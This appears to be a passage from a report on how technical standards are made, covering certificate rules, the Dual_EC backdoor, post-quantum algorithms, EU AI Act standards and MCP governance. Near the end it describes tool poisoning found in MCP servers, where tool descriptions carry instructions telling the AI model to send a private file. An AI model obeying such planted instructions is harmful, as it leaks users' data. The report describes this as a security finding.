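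Apple then imposed the limit on its own. Clint Wilson (2020), in *About upcoming limits on trusted certificates*, announced that Apple's devices would trust certificates issued from September 2020 only if they were valid for 398 days or less. Few websites were willing to lose visitors with iPhones, so the certificate authorities had to comply. Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla replied that "the ball is already rolling", though she would have preferred an agreement in the Forum.

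In April 2025, the Forum voted on a proposal from Apple to cut the maximum to 47 days by 2029. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), 25 authorities and all four browser makers voted yes, five authorities abstained and nobody voted no. Discussion and voting took less than 11 weeks. The authorities knew by then that a browser maker could set a limit without them, so their lack of opposition is weak evidence that they had changed their minds. TWCA, a Taiwanese authority that abstained, thought the final step from 100 days to 47 was too drastic and warned that sites unable to automate might give up encryption.

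The ballot also limits how long an authority can reuse an earlier check that a customer controls a domain. An authority could use a faulty check to issue a new certificate on the last permitted day, and that certificate would then last for its full lifetime. One faulty check can therefore do harm for up to the reuse period plus the certificate's lifetime.

| Rule in force | Maximum lifetime | Maximum reuse of a domain check | Longest effect of a faulty check |
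|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 825 days | 825 days | 1,650 days |
| Early 2026 | 398 days | 398 days | 796 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | 400 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | 57 days |

The 200-day limit is now in force. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates automatically, already has a shorter standard lifetime of 90 days and will reduce it to 64 on 10 February 2027, according to its *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026).

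The Forum cannot punish an authority that breaks the rules. As DigiCert explains, browser makers decide which authorities to trust. In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures, broken promises to improve and a lack of measurable progress. One of the last incidents involved about 26,000 certificates that lacked a required piece of information. The omission posed little danger, but Entrust was slow to stop issuing the certificates and to revoke them, which made browser makers doubt that it would act quickly in a dangerous case.

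Google Chrome continued to accept Entrust certificates issued before 12 November 2024, so that existing customers could find another authority before their certificates expired. To prevent backdating, Chrome relied on the timestamps that certificates receive when authorities enter them in public logs. DigiCert lists cut-off dates later that month for Apple and Mozilla. Wilkinson (2024), in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, expressed Entrust's disappointment and promised improvement, but the company sold its public certificate business to a competitor in January 2025.

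### Dual_EC_DRBG

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the cryptographic standards that federal agencies must follow. In June 2006, it published four methods for generating random numbers, which computers need to create secret keys. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. An ISO/IEC standard had included Dual_EC_DRBG since 2005.

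Dual_EC uses two published points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. Slightly simplified, the generator holds a secret number *s* and multiplies both points by it. It turns *sP* into the next secret number and releases most of *sQ* as its random output. This is safe as long as nobody knows how the two points are related. But suppose the person who chose them knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. From the output, that person can work out *sQ*, trying about 65,000 possibilities for the 16 bits the generator holds back. Multiplying by *d* then gives

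*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

which is the next secret number, and with it all later output. Nobody else can find *d* from *P* and *Q* with any practical amount of computing.

Two cryptographers at the Canadian company Certicom described the danger in a patent application in January 2005. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented it at a major conference in August 2007. They could show that a back door was possible but not that anyone had the key to it, and NIST left the method in place. The standard included instructions for generating new points, but products had to use the published ones to pass government validation.

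In September 2013, the New York Times reported on NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden, in which the agency described how it had become the sole editor of the standard that included Dual_EC. Within days, NIST advised against using Dual_EC, and in June 2015 it removed the algorithm from the final revised standard. Comment rounds, national delegations and ballots had all failed to keep it out. They let people object, but few participants had the expertise to challenge the NSA, and critics bore the burden of proof.

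Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, had used Dual_EC with a different *Q*. In December 2015, it disclosed unauthorised code in its firewalls, and outside researchers found that someone had replaced Juniper's *Q* in 2012. By changing this one number, the intruder had turned a suspected American back door into their own, which let anyone who knew the matching *d* decrypt customers' traffic.

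In 2014, a panel that included Vint Cerf and the cryptographer Ron Rivest reviewed NIST's procedures and recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and stop depending on the NSA's judgment. In a 2016 document on its process, NIST committed to publishing the comments it receives, acknowledging the NSA's contributions and using open competitions where appropriate. The law still requires NIST to consult the NSA.

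ISO/IEC delegates also became more suspicious of the NSA. In 2018, their committee on security techniques dropped two NSA ciphers, Simon and Speck, after experts from several countries objected that they didn't trust the agency's explanations. Having national delegations helped, because one government could not easily overrule the others. But a different ISO/IEC committee standardised both ciphers for radio tags that same year.

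### Competitions and the break of SIKE

NIST chose the AES cipher by open competition between 1997 and 2001, and used the same approach to find encryption that can withstand quantum computers, known as post-quantum cryptography. A large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect most internet traffic today. In December 2016, NIST invited proposals for replacements. A year later it accepted 69 candidates, published them all and asked the public to attack them.

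Rivalry helps in such a contest because, as in NIST's competition, a team can improve its own chances by finding a flaw in another team's design, and everybody benefits from knowing about the flaw. In the economic models of committees, competitors instead hold out against each other, and the delay is mostly waste. Attackers broke several of the NIST candidates within weeks. Rainbow, one of three finalists for digital signatures, lasted until February 2022, when Ward Beullens showed that a laptop could recover a secret key in a weekend.

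SIKE, whose basic design dated from 2011, lasted even longer. It attracted attention because its keys were small. On 5 July 2022, NIST selected four other algorithms for standardisation and moved SIKE to a further round of study. On 30 July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that recovered a key for SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on one processor core. The attack combined extra information that SIKE made public with a 1997 theorem in pure geometry that nobody had thought to apply to it.

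Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE in real web connections in 2019. They combined it with conventional encryption, which an attacker would also have had to break, so the new attack alone did not expose the recorded traffic. NIST published its first three post-quantum standards on 13 August 2024, nearly eight years after its call for proposals. The long process kept SIKE and Rainbow out of the standards, but it does not prove that the schemes that remain are secure, since SIKE lasted more than four years in the competition before it was broken.

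### The lattice results of November 2026

Two of the three standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, depend on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. To break them, an attacker has to solve problems such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position. Both use module lattices to keep keys small, but the repeating structure of these lattices might also help an attacker.

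On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published an attack on certain module-lattice problems that one of its AI models had found. Two weeks earlier, it had shared its results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), who published their opinion on the same day. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack needs a quantum computer and runs in quasi-polynomial time. For a lattice built from components of size *n*, with the number of components fixed, the work is

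*n*^O(log *n*)

The number of operations grows far more slowly with *n* than cryptographers had expected. Doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would raise it from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹ if it were exactly *n* to the power log₂ *n*, compared with 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹² for an attack that took 2ⁿ operations.

The formula hides large constants, so these figures illustrate growth rather than estimate the actual work required. CIRG found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks require vastly less work but are still far from practical. The standards also fix *n* at 256 and increase security by adding components, so the formula's slow growth in *n* does not directly apply to them. Anthropic reported no better attacks on lattices without the special structure, and some of its other results strengthen the case for using those lattices.

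CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon, but can't tell whether they will threaten the standards. It advises organisations to continue the move to post-quantum encryption, choose the highest security level they can support and combine methods that rest on different mathematics. It also wants standards bodies to approve more varied designs, even if they are less efficient.

NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to speed up their transition, starting with high-risk systems. Public review therefore produced an expert assessment on the day of publication and an official position three days later, without reopening the standard.

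Another set of findings is harder to assess because it isn't public. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December, American security agencies said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that NIST's statement doesn't name the affected algorithms, so outside experts must guess from scraps of information. Secrecy may give operators time to fix their systems before criminals learn of a weakness. But it also suspends the open criticism that NIST's competitions depend on, and users must again trust a few insiders, as they did with Dual_EC.

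### Fixing and retiring broken standards

Old versions often survived for years after a public warning, even when a replacement was available.

| Old version | Public warning | Replacement available | End of the old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEP | August 2001 | April 2003 | June 2010, in shops that accept cards |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | August 2007 | Already in the same standard | June 2015, in NIST's standard |
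| SSL 3.0 | October 2014 | Already in wide use | More than 10% of sites still supported it in late 2017 |
| RSA and elliptic curves, against quantum computers | 1994 | August 2024 | After 2035, under NIST's draft timetable |

Emergency fixes were quick when somebody had already prepared an alternative. The Wi-Fi Alliance could base WPA on an existing draft, and browser makers could turn off SSL 3.0 because nearly all sites also supported a newer protocol. NIST is less well prepared for a practical attack on module lattices. Its third post-quantum standard, for signatures, doesn't use lattices, but ML-KEM, its only finished post-quantum standard for exchanging keys, relies on them. NIST chose a backup, HQC, in March 2025 and is still standardising it (Hay, *NIST Changed the PQC Landscape Again. What Happens When Your Algorithm Changes?*).

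Attacking a design before adoption worked for TLS 1.3 and SIKE partly because their designers had made precise claims. Anyone could run Castryck and Decru's program and watch it recover a SIKE secret key. Testers can't check a duty of loyalty to the user this way, but they can check a rule that an agent must never pay without the user's confirmation, because a single unconfirmed payment would show a failure.

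Strong enforcement spreads a standard's mistakes as well as its protections. Browser makers forced certificate authorities to accept shorter certificate lifetimes, which probably made the web safer. But government validation pushed companies towards using the suspect elliptic-curve points in the Dual_EC random number generator. Anyone who can impose a safety rule therefore also needs a quick way to withdraw it.

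Retirement dates help only if somebody sets and enforces them. In November 2024, NIST published a draft proposal to discourage RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 and prohibit them after 2035, and Regenscheid (2026) listed that proposal in slides for NIST. According to Soghoian, NIST now plans a faster timetable. Certificates are easier to retire because each has an expiry date that browsers check, whereas an old WEP router works until someone unplugs it. Once the 47-day limit applies, the last certificate issued under an outdated rule will stop working within seven weeks.

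## Formal bodies and governments on AI agents

The European Union can enforce rules by law, whereas browser makers enforce them through their software. It has long left the technical detail of its rules for products such as toys and lifts to formal standards, and it took the same approach in its AI Act of 2024. The Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, secure and open to human oversight, and harmonised standards are supposed to specify how companies can meet these requirements.

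The EU AI Act has no category for agents. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk because the Act treats hiring as a sensitive use, while an agent that books restaurants usually isn't. The general-purpose models behind both agents fall under other provisions, for which the Commission relied on a code of practice instead of standards. The EU therefore tried the slower standards process for high-risk systems and a faster code of practice for general-purpose models at almost the same time.

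### The AI Act's late standards

CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023 the European Commission asked them to deliver standards in ten areas by April 2025. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists the areas, which include risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity.

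That deadline was unrealistic. It allowed 23 months, compared with ISO's limit of 36, and lawmakers were still negotiating the Act for much of that time. They published the final text only nine months before the standards were due. JTC 21 did not start its risk management standard until April 2024, according to *AI Risk Management*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. In the month of the deadline, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the work would probably finish in 2026.

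The Commission issued a new request in June 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the deadline as August 2025, but a presentation in the Council of the EU's files gives August 2026. Only one standard was ready by August 2026.

In October 2025, the boards that supervise CEN and CENELEC adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures to speed up standards. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts before the working groups gave final comments. If a draft then passed its enquiry (the public comment round and national vote), JTC 21 could publish it without the usual second vote and would save any comments for the next edition. The aim was to have the standards ready by the end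 of 2026.

The law firm CMS reports that some drafters thought the shortened process was likely to seriously harm standardisation, and that critics saw a threat to consensus. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, reports that JTC 21's chair wrote a plan for carrying out the measures that took these concerns into account.

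The shortcut failed the first time it was tried. On 14 October 2025, the working group on quality management unanimously agreed on a draft of EN 18286, which tells AI companies how to organise and document their work. The draft went to enquiry, and in January 2026 the national members rejected it. Too few members voted in favour, and support was also too low when votes were weighted by population, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The members sent 1,288 comments. The editor proposed an answer to each, and the experts set aside five days in London in March to discuss the answers still in dispute.

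EN 18286 therefore needed the second vote after all, which closed on 11 June, according to the iTeh Standards catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard in July, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) declared, "This standard changes everything". Its legal effect depended on the Commission, whose decision to cite it took effect on 14 October 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. This was exactly a year after the working group had agreed on the draft and 41 months after the first request.

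| What the EU planned | Planned date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Standards under the first request | April 2025 | None ready |
| Standards under the second request | August 2025 or August 2026 (sources differ) | One ready by August 2026 |
| Standards under the October 2025 measures | End of 2026 | One cited by 21 October 2026, the rest still in development |
| High-risk rules for sensitive uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
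| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The last two rows result from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the AI Act. In its opening paragraphs, the European Union lists delays in preparing standards among the reasons for the amendment. Parliament approved the law on 16 June 2026 and the member states' governments approved it on 29 June (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026). According to the law firm Cooley, it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

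A late standard usually leaves companies unsure how to follow a rule. Here the delay also postponed the rule itself, by 16 months for sensitive uses and 12 months for regulated products.

The Act lets the European Commission get around a stalled committee by adopting its own "common specifications" if harmonised standards are missing or inadequate. This resembles the tie-breaker that Farrell and Simcoe proposed for deadlocked committees. But in February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that although it was worried about the delay, it was not planning common specifications at that stage. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps. Committee members who disagreed about a draft therefore had little reason to fear that the Commission would settle the matter for them. It's hard to know how much of the delay came from such disagreements,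 since the subject was also new and the legal text kept changing.

The cybersecurity standard is probably the unfinished draft most relevant to agents. It went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date given in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. If its technical content doesn't change, it will be 19 months old when the first high-risk rules apply. In that time, the length of tasks that agents can complete would grow 27-fold at METR's four-month doubling time, or threefold at the slower 12-month doubling time.

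In February 2026, JTC 21 still covered logging, transparency and human oversight in one document. A later list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, has a separate draft for each. A separate text on human oversight could be easier to revise as agents work for longer without supervision.

European work specifically on agents may have to wait. On 30 September 2025, the technical board stopped registering new AI projects that had no direct link to the Commission's request. The freeze lasts until the requested standards have been through enquiry and the responsible working group has dealt with the comments. A proposal for a separate European standard on agents' payments, for example, would have to wait for drafts that were first due in April 2025.

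### Why a management standard came first

EN 18286 sets requirements for companies more than for their software. It covers how a provider of AI systems controls development, keeps records and assigns responsibility. SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, had already written a similar standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which appeared in December 2023 after roughly three years of work. It requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assess risks, put people in charge of them, audit the results and correct any problems.

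None of these instructions depends on how capable an agent is, so a company can follow them for a chatbot one year and for an agent with access to the company's bank account the next. A technical test goes out of date sooner, as METR's did, because it includes particular tasks.

Management standards last partly because they leave the difficult decisions to the company. The draft on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but according to DIN's summary it doesn't specify what level is acceptable. A provider could decide that one unauthorised payment in a thousand is acceptable, document this and satisfy that part of the standard. The draft may therefore need little revision, but someone still has to set the threshold, and it can go out of date.

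The EU could not simply reuse ISO/IEC 42001 because the Commission found "foundational differences" between the standard's concept of risk and the AI Act's. The Act is about harm to people's health, safety and rights, while a management standard mostly helps an organisation reach its own goals. CEN and CENELEC are still considering adopting the standard as a European one, which would have no legal effect under the Act. A company might therefore run one management system for its customers and another for the regulator, though much of the paperwork would overlap.

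SC 42's own work on agents starts with vocabulary. After its October 2025 meeting in Sydney, it planned to amend two 2022 standards, one on AI terms and one on machine-learning systems, to cover agentic AI. Anthropic had introduced MCP almost a year earlier. Programmers could connect an agent to a calendar without an official definition of an agent, but regulators need that definition to decide which products a rule covers.

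Several of SC 42's other projects would apply to agents without being written for them:

- guidance on human oversight, which was in its final ballot in February 2026
- a framework for reporting AI incidents
- requirements for organisations in which people and AI systems work as a team, proposed in early 2026
- a document on red teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers

SC 42 is writing the red-teaming document as a Technical Specification, one of the lighter formats. That seems a good choice because methods of attacking agents change quickly.

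### The Code of Practice

The AI Act provided for a code of practice that companies could follow for general-purpose models until standards existed. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, most of them academics, to write it. Nearly a thousand people and organisations registered to comment. Work began on 30 September 2024, drafts followed in November, December and March, and the final text came out on 10 July 2025, a little over nine months after the start. The code was ten weeks late but arrived three weeks before the obligations it explains took effect.

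The experts were faster than JTC 21 mainly because they decided what went into the text. They had to read the comments, but no country could vote the draft down, and they didn't need to satisfy every objector. They also had a deadline that the EU did not move.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that it does.

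The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. It requires their makers to assess four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control. Evaluators must give a model the tools and surrounding software that its users are likely to give it, so they can't test it only as a chatbot if people will run it as an agent. The chapter's possible safeguards include ways to identify models and communication protocols that could make groups of agents safer. If a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, such as one where it copies its own weights to another computer, the company must send a first report within five days.

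The code has no rule on when an agent must ask its user for permission. It requires evaluations to be state of the art but leaves many of the methods open. This requirement helps the code keep up, because companies have to adopt better tests as they become available, without waiting for a new edition. But companies and regulators can disagree about what counts as state of the art.

Even the organisational requirements in the EU's code of practice needed explaining. In October 2026, 15 months after the final text, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analysed a single commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. Most of the report concerns one measure, which divides this responsibility into overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and checking that it was done properly. The report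 adds a detailed checklist, which a slower process might have put in the code itself.

The code also has a weaker legal status than harmonised standards, which alone give companies a presumption that they comply with the law, according to European Parliament Research. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested such standards for general-purpose models. In February 2026 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry that included how the Commission decided whether to give the code general validity through a formal legal act, according to Digital Policy Alert.

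The Commission can still act against companies. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect in August 2026, and by November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### Starting from a finished draft

A formal body can save time by starting from a draft that someone else has written. In January 2025 the British government published a voluntary code on the cybersecurity of AI and took it to ETSI, one of Europe's three recognised standards bodies. ETSI issued it as a technical specification that April. National standards bodies then approved it, and by January 2026 it was a full European Standard, EN 304 223. It requires developers to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, a rule well suited to agents.

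ETSI finished its standard in about a year, while JTC 21's cybersecurity draft is still unfinished. ETSI started from a nearly complete text, which surely helped. Its participants also had less to disagree about, because following the standard doesn't give companies a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. This fits Simcoe's findings on commercial conflict at the IETF.

China's committee on cybersecurity standards also began with a lighter document. It published security requirements for generative AI services in February 2024 and turned them into a national standard 14 months later. Both deal mainly with training data and the content that services such as chatbots produce, not with what an agent may do on a user's behalf.

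In the United States, NIST is deliberately trying this approach with its "zero drafts" project, which began in 2025. NIST collects public comments, writes as complete a text as it can and gives it to a standards body, which puts it through its normal procedure. The first two subjects were documentation of AI models and datasets, and methods for testing AI systems.

Zero drafts could save many months of writing and argument because people work out the details in public first. But a draft that everyone present in JTC 21's working group supported still failed the national vote. A zero draft is more likely to succeed if the people who will vote on it have commented early.

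It also gives whoever writes it a lot of influence, like the influence the NSA had over Dual_EC. NIST's public comment rounds make a repeat of that less likely if independent experts have time to take part.

NIST also has a programme specifically for agents, the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three pillars: supporting industry-led standards and American leadership in international bodies, helping communities develop and maintain open-source protocols, and funding research on agents' security and identity. Through the first two pillars, NIST is supporting formal committees and open-source projects at the same time.

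In the initiative's first steps, CAISI asked for information on agent security by 9 March, and another part of NIST asked for comments by 2 April on a paper about identity and authorisation. Identity and authorisation cover how a website can know whose agent it is dealing with and what the agent may do. CAISI also planned sessions from April onwards where companies could explain what stops them from adopting AI, and agents in particular.

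NIST promised guidelines and further research "in the months ahead", but the announcement gave no date for any standard. It therefore has no deadline to miss, and no law depends on it finishing its work. But NIST relies on industry to write the standards, and it can't impose a rule if companies don't want one.

### Who gets a say

The delays might be worth accepting if formal standards are more legitimate than the alternatives. Supporters can point first to the standards' legal force. Once the Commission has cited a standard, it is up to the authorities to prove that a company following it has broken the law. Such a standard should arguably face more scrutiny than one companies are free to ignore. The Commission must check it against the Act before citing it, and afterwards any member state or the European Parliament can formally object. If the objection is justified, the Commission can restrict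 or withdraw the citation.

National representation also gives countries some power over a standard. The experts who drafted EN 18286 were unanimous, but the countries still sent it back. No one could have sent back the Code of Practice. But the comments and working documents are confidential, so outsiders can't easily judge whether five more months of work made the standard better or just more acceptable.

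Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. The Commission replied that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's participants. The survey was answered by 146 of the 195 people eligible, and ETUC cautions in its newsletter that the respondents may not be representative.

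Head counts don't measure influence, because a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting, while a charity's expert may have to fit meetings around another job. In a presentation to committee officers, ETUC (2026) complained that only professional standardisers can afford to take part. Its members can vote only through the 34 national bodies, and it doesn't have an expert to send to each one. ETUC can also give a formal opinion on a standard, but it described this right as having "limited teeth". The EU tries to compensate with funding, but ETUC's grant averages €366,000 a year for its standards work on all subjects.

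People outside the committee can't check who is right, because CEN and CENELEC don't publish the experts' employers or the minutes of meetings. Participants must not reveal each other's affiliations without consent. Even the Commission sees only which national body appointed each expert. After a 14-month inquiry, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) concluded on 25 November that the Commission had done nothing improper, because it reviews the standards properly and is working to involve civil society. The Ombudsman still suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness. The IETF is more open in this respect because its mailing lists are public.

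Price is another barrier. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80. Standards bodies depend on such sales for part of their income but, as with OSI, the price may put off students and small organisations. In March 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public has an overriding interest in seeing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission interprets the ruling as covering only standards it has already cited, and by then it is too late to comment on the draft. It adds that anyone can comment during the enquiry. The EESC, an EU advisory committee of employers, unions and other groups, calls for easier public access in its opinion *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*.

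The hardest criticism to answer is that engineers end up making value judgements. A standard on bias has to address how much unequal treatment is tolerable, and a standard on human oversight has to address how much checking people can expect. The risk-management draft lets each provider set its own level of acceptable risk, but this only moves the judgement from a committee to a company with an interest in the answer. The Commission can reject a standard that protects people less than the Act requires, which is a real safeguard, but the Act doesn't set numerical limits either.

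The Code of Practice has the same problem, with 13 appointed experts in place of a committee. An open-source project would have it too if its maintainers decided when an agent must ask before paying. Someone has to choose how much an agent may spend without asking. Engineers can estimate how often agents make mistakes and how often people approve requests without reading them, but they have no special authority to decide how much of a customer's money it is acceptable to risk.

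## Open-source projects and the IETF on agent protocols

The EU waited 41 months for its first harmonised standard on AI. In less than 21 months, the open-source project behind MCP published five versions of the protocol without approval from any government or formal standards body, and MCP became the usual way to connect AI applications to tools and data.

An AI application, such as a chatbot or a coding agent, contains an MCP client, and whoever offers a tool runs an MCP server for it. The client requests a list of the server's tools, in which each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and the format of the inputs. The AI model uses the descriptions to pick a tool and fills in the inputs. The client then sends the call, and the server returns the result. With MCP, connecting ten applications to twenty tools takes ten clients and twenty servers, instead of the 200 separate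 connectors that programmers might otherwise have to write.

### Five versions of MCP

Each version takes its name from a date.

| Version | Main changes | Months since the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | First version, without authorisation | – |
| 26 March 2025 | Authorisation for servers on the web, labels for destructive tools, several requests in one message | 4.6 |
| 18 June 2025 | Separate servers for issuing permissions, tighter limits on where a permission works, one request per message again | 2.8 |
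| 25 November 2025 | New way for applications to identify themselves, experimental support for long-running tasks | 5.3 |
| 28 July 2026 | No more protocol-level sessions | 8.0 |

The gaps between revisions average 5.2 months, and the latest is the longest. If revisions came eight months apart, the open-source specification in the earlier comparison would have an average age of 3 + 1 + 8/2 = 8 months instead of 5.5. That is still about a tenth of the formal standard's 78 months.

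MCP's maintainers have also reversed decisions quickly. The March 2025 version let a client put several requests into one message. The June version removed this feature 84 days later, a change that would have required a new project at ISO.

Anyone can propose a change to MCP by writing a Specification Enhancement Proposal, which explains the problem, the solution and the effect on existing software. The proposal needs a sponsor among the project's maintainers. The core maintainers, a small group that meets regularly, then accept it, reject it or send it back for revision. An accepted proposal becomes final only when it has a working reference implementation, which the IETF does not usually require for a Proposed Standard. The final proposal goes into the next dated version of the specification.

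Anthropic owned the project at first, but its competitors adopted MCP anyway. OpenAI announced support in March 2025 and Google in April, less than five months after the launch. Neither had a comparable protocol in wide use, so they had little to rebuild. The economic models predict that fights over standards will be short in such cases.

In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The highest-paying founding members also included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Cloudflare and Bloomberg. Under the Linux Foundation's usual arrangement, each of these members appoints one voting representative to the governing board, and members that pay less elect a few more. The board controls the budget and admits new projects, but it doesn't vote on MCP's text. The maintainers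 still decide that, and the lead maintainers can veto a change.

The move protects competitors against Anthropic closing the protocol or changing its licence, but it does less for people outside the industry. A consumer group can comment on a proposal in public, as it could at WHATWG, but it has no vote on the text and would have to pay for a vote on the budget.

### Authorisation and sessions

The first version had no rules for how a server should check who was calling it. This mattered less for the many early servers that ran on the user's own computer, but a server on the web has to check which users' calendars an unfamiliar agent is allowed to open.

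The March 2025 version of MCP used OAuth for authorisation. OAuth is an IETF protocol that lets an application act for a user without the user's password. The user logs in to the service and approves the request, and the application receives a token, a string of characters that the service accepts as proof of permission. MCP's first design made server owners responsible for both issuing and checking tokens, which was a lot of security-critical work for someone who only wanted to offer a tool. In June the maintainers assigned the issuing of tokens to a separate authorisation server, which many companies already run, and left the MCP server to check them.

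The June version also dealt with stolen access tokens. When a user connects an agent to both a calendar and a malicious server, the malicious server can read the user's appointments if it obtains a token that the calendar accepts. Applications must therefore name the server they want a token for, and servers must refuse tokens meant for other servers.

The IETF had supplied both parts. The method for naming a token's destination had been an RFC since 2020, and the format in which a server points to its authorisation server became an RFC in April 2025, two months before MCP required it. In November 2025 MCP's maintainers adopted another OAuth proposal while it was still an Internet-Draft. MCP could add security quickly because people at the IETF, a slower organisation, had spent years working on it.

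Authorisation remains optional in MCP, and its authorisation rules cover only servers that applications reach over the web. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but notes that the protocol cannot enforce this. A server can label a tool as destructive so that applications ask the user before running it. However, the server's owner writes the label, and applications have to treat labels from untrusted servers as unreliable.

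The 2026 version removed sessions, which programmers already used. In earlier versions, a web server could give each client a session ID, which the client sent back with every request so that the server could link it to earlier ones. Each request had to reach a machine that had the session's data, which is awkward for a service that runs on thousands of machines. A participant in an IETF meeting on 23 July pointed out that the coming version would drop both the sessions and the ID, according to the IETF (2026) minutes. Any machine can then answer any request, but programmers whose servers relied on sessions have to store that information in another way.

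### Studies of deployed servers

A new version of MCP protects people only after programmers adopt it and use it properly. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan et al., 2025) examined 1,899 open-source MCP servers with software that looks for known kinds of mistakes in code, and found general security vulnerabilities in 7.2% of them, or about 137 servers. The study also used a scanner made for MCP, which found "tool poisoning" in 5.5% of the servers it checked. In tool poisoning, a tool's description contains instructions aimed at the AI model, such as an order to send the tool a private file along with the request. The model reads the description to decide which tool to use, so the instructions can work before anybody calls the tool.

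A scanner's warning does not prove that an attacker could exploit the flaw, and scanners also miss flaws. But agents often connect to several servers. If an agent used ten servers drawn at random from a population in which 7.2% are vulnerable, the chance that at least one of them was vulnerable would be

1 − 0.928¹⁰ ≈ 53%

Real users don't choose at random, and popular servers may be better maintained.

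Authorisation spread slowly. In October 2025, seven months after MCP adopted OAuth, the security company Astrix reported that of roughly 5,200 open-source servers, about 53% relied on long-lived passwords or keys and 8.5% used OAuth. The specification explains part of this gap, because it tells local servers not to use its OAuth rules. That exception does not apply to servers on the open web. Another security company, Knostic, found 1,862 of those in July 2025 and checked 119 by hand. All 119 listed their tools to a caller who had not logged in. Both companies sell protection against such problems, and some servers may be public on purpose.

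These figures come from 2025 and don't show how servers have done under the later versions, but they suggest that the one-month adoption time in the open-source example is too short for security features. If authorisation takes 12 months to reach most servers, the average age of the rule is 3 + 12 + 8/2 = 19 months, most of it from adoption.

### A2A, Agentic Resource Discovery and overlapping proposals

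Google announced A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. It has developed about as fast as MCP, and its users have also had to rewrite working programs. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* explains to programmers moving from version 0.3 how version 1.0 changed the messages. An agent that used to report a task as "working" now reports "TASK_STATE_WORKING", and the field that identified each object's type has been removed. A program that looks for the old word will not recognise the new one, so companies have to update both the sending and receiving programs or support two versions.

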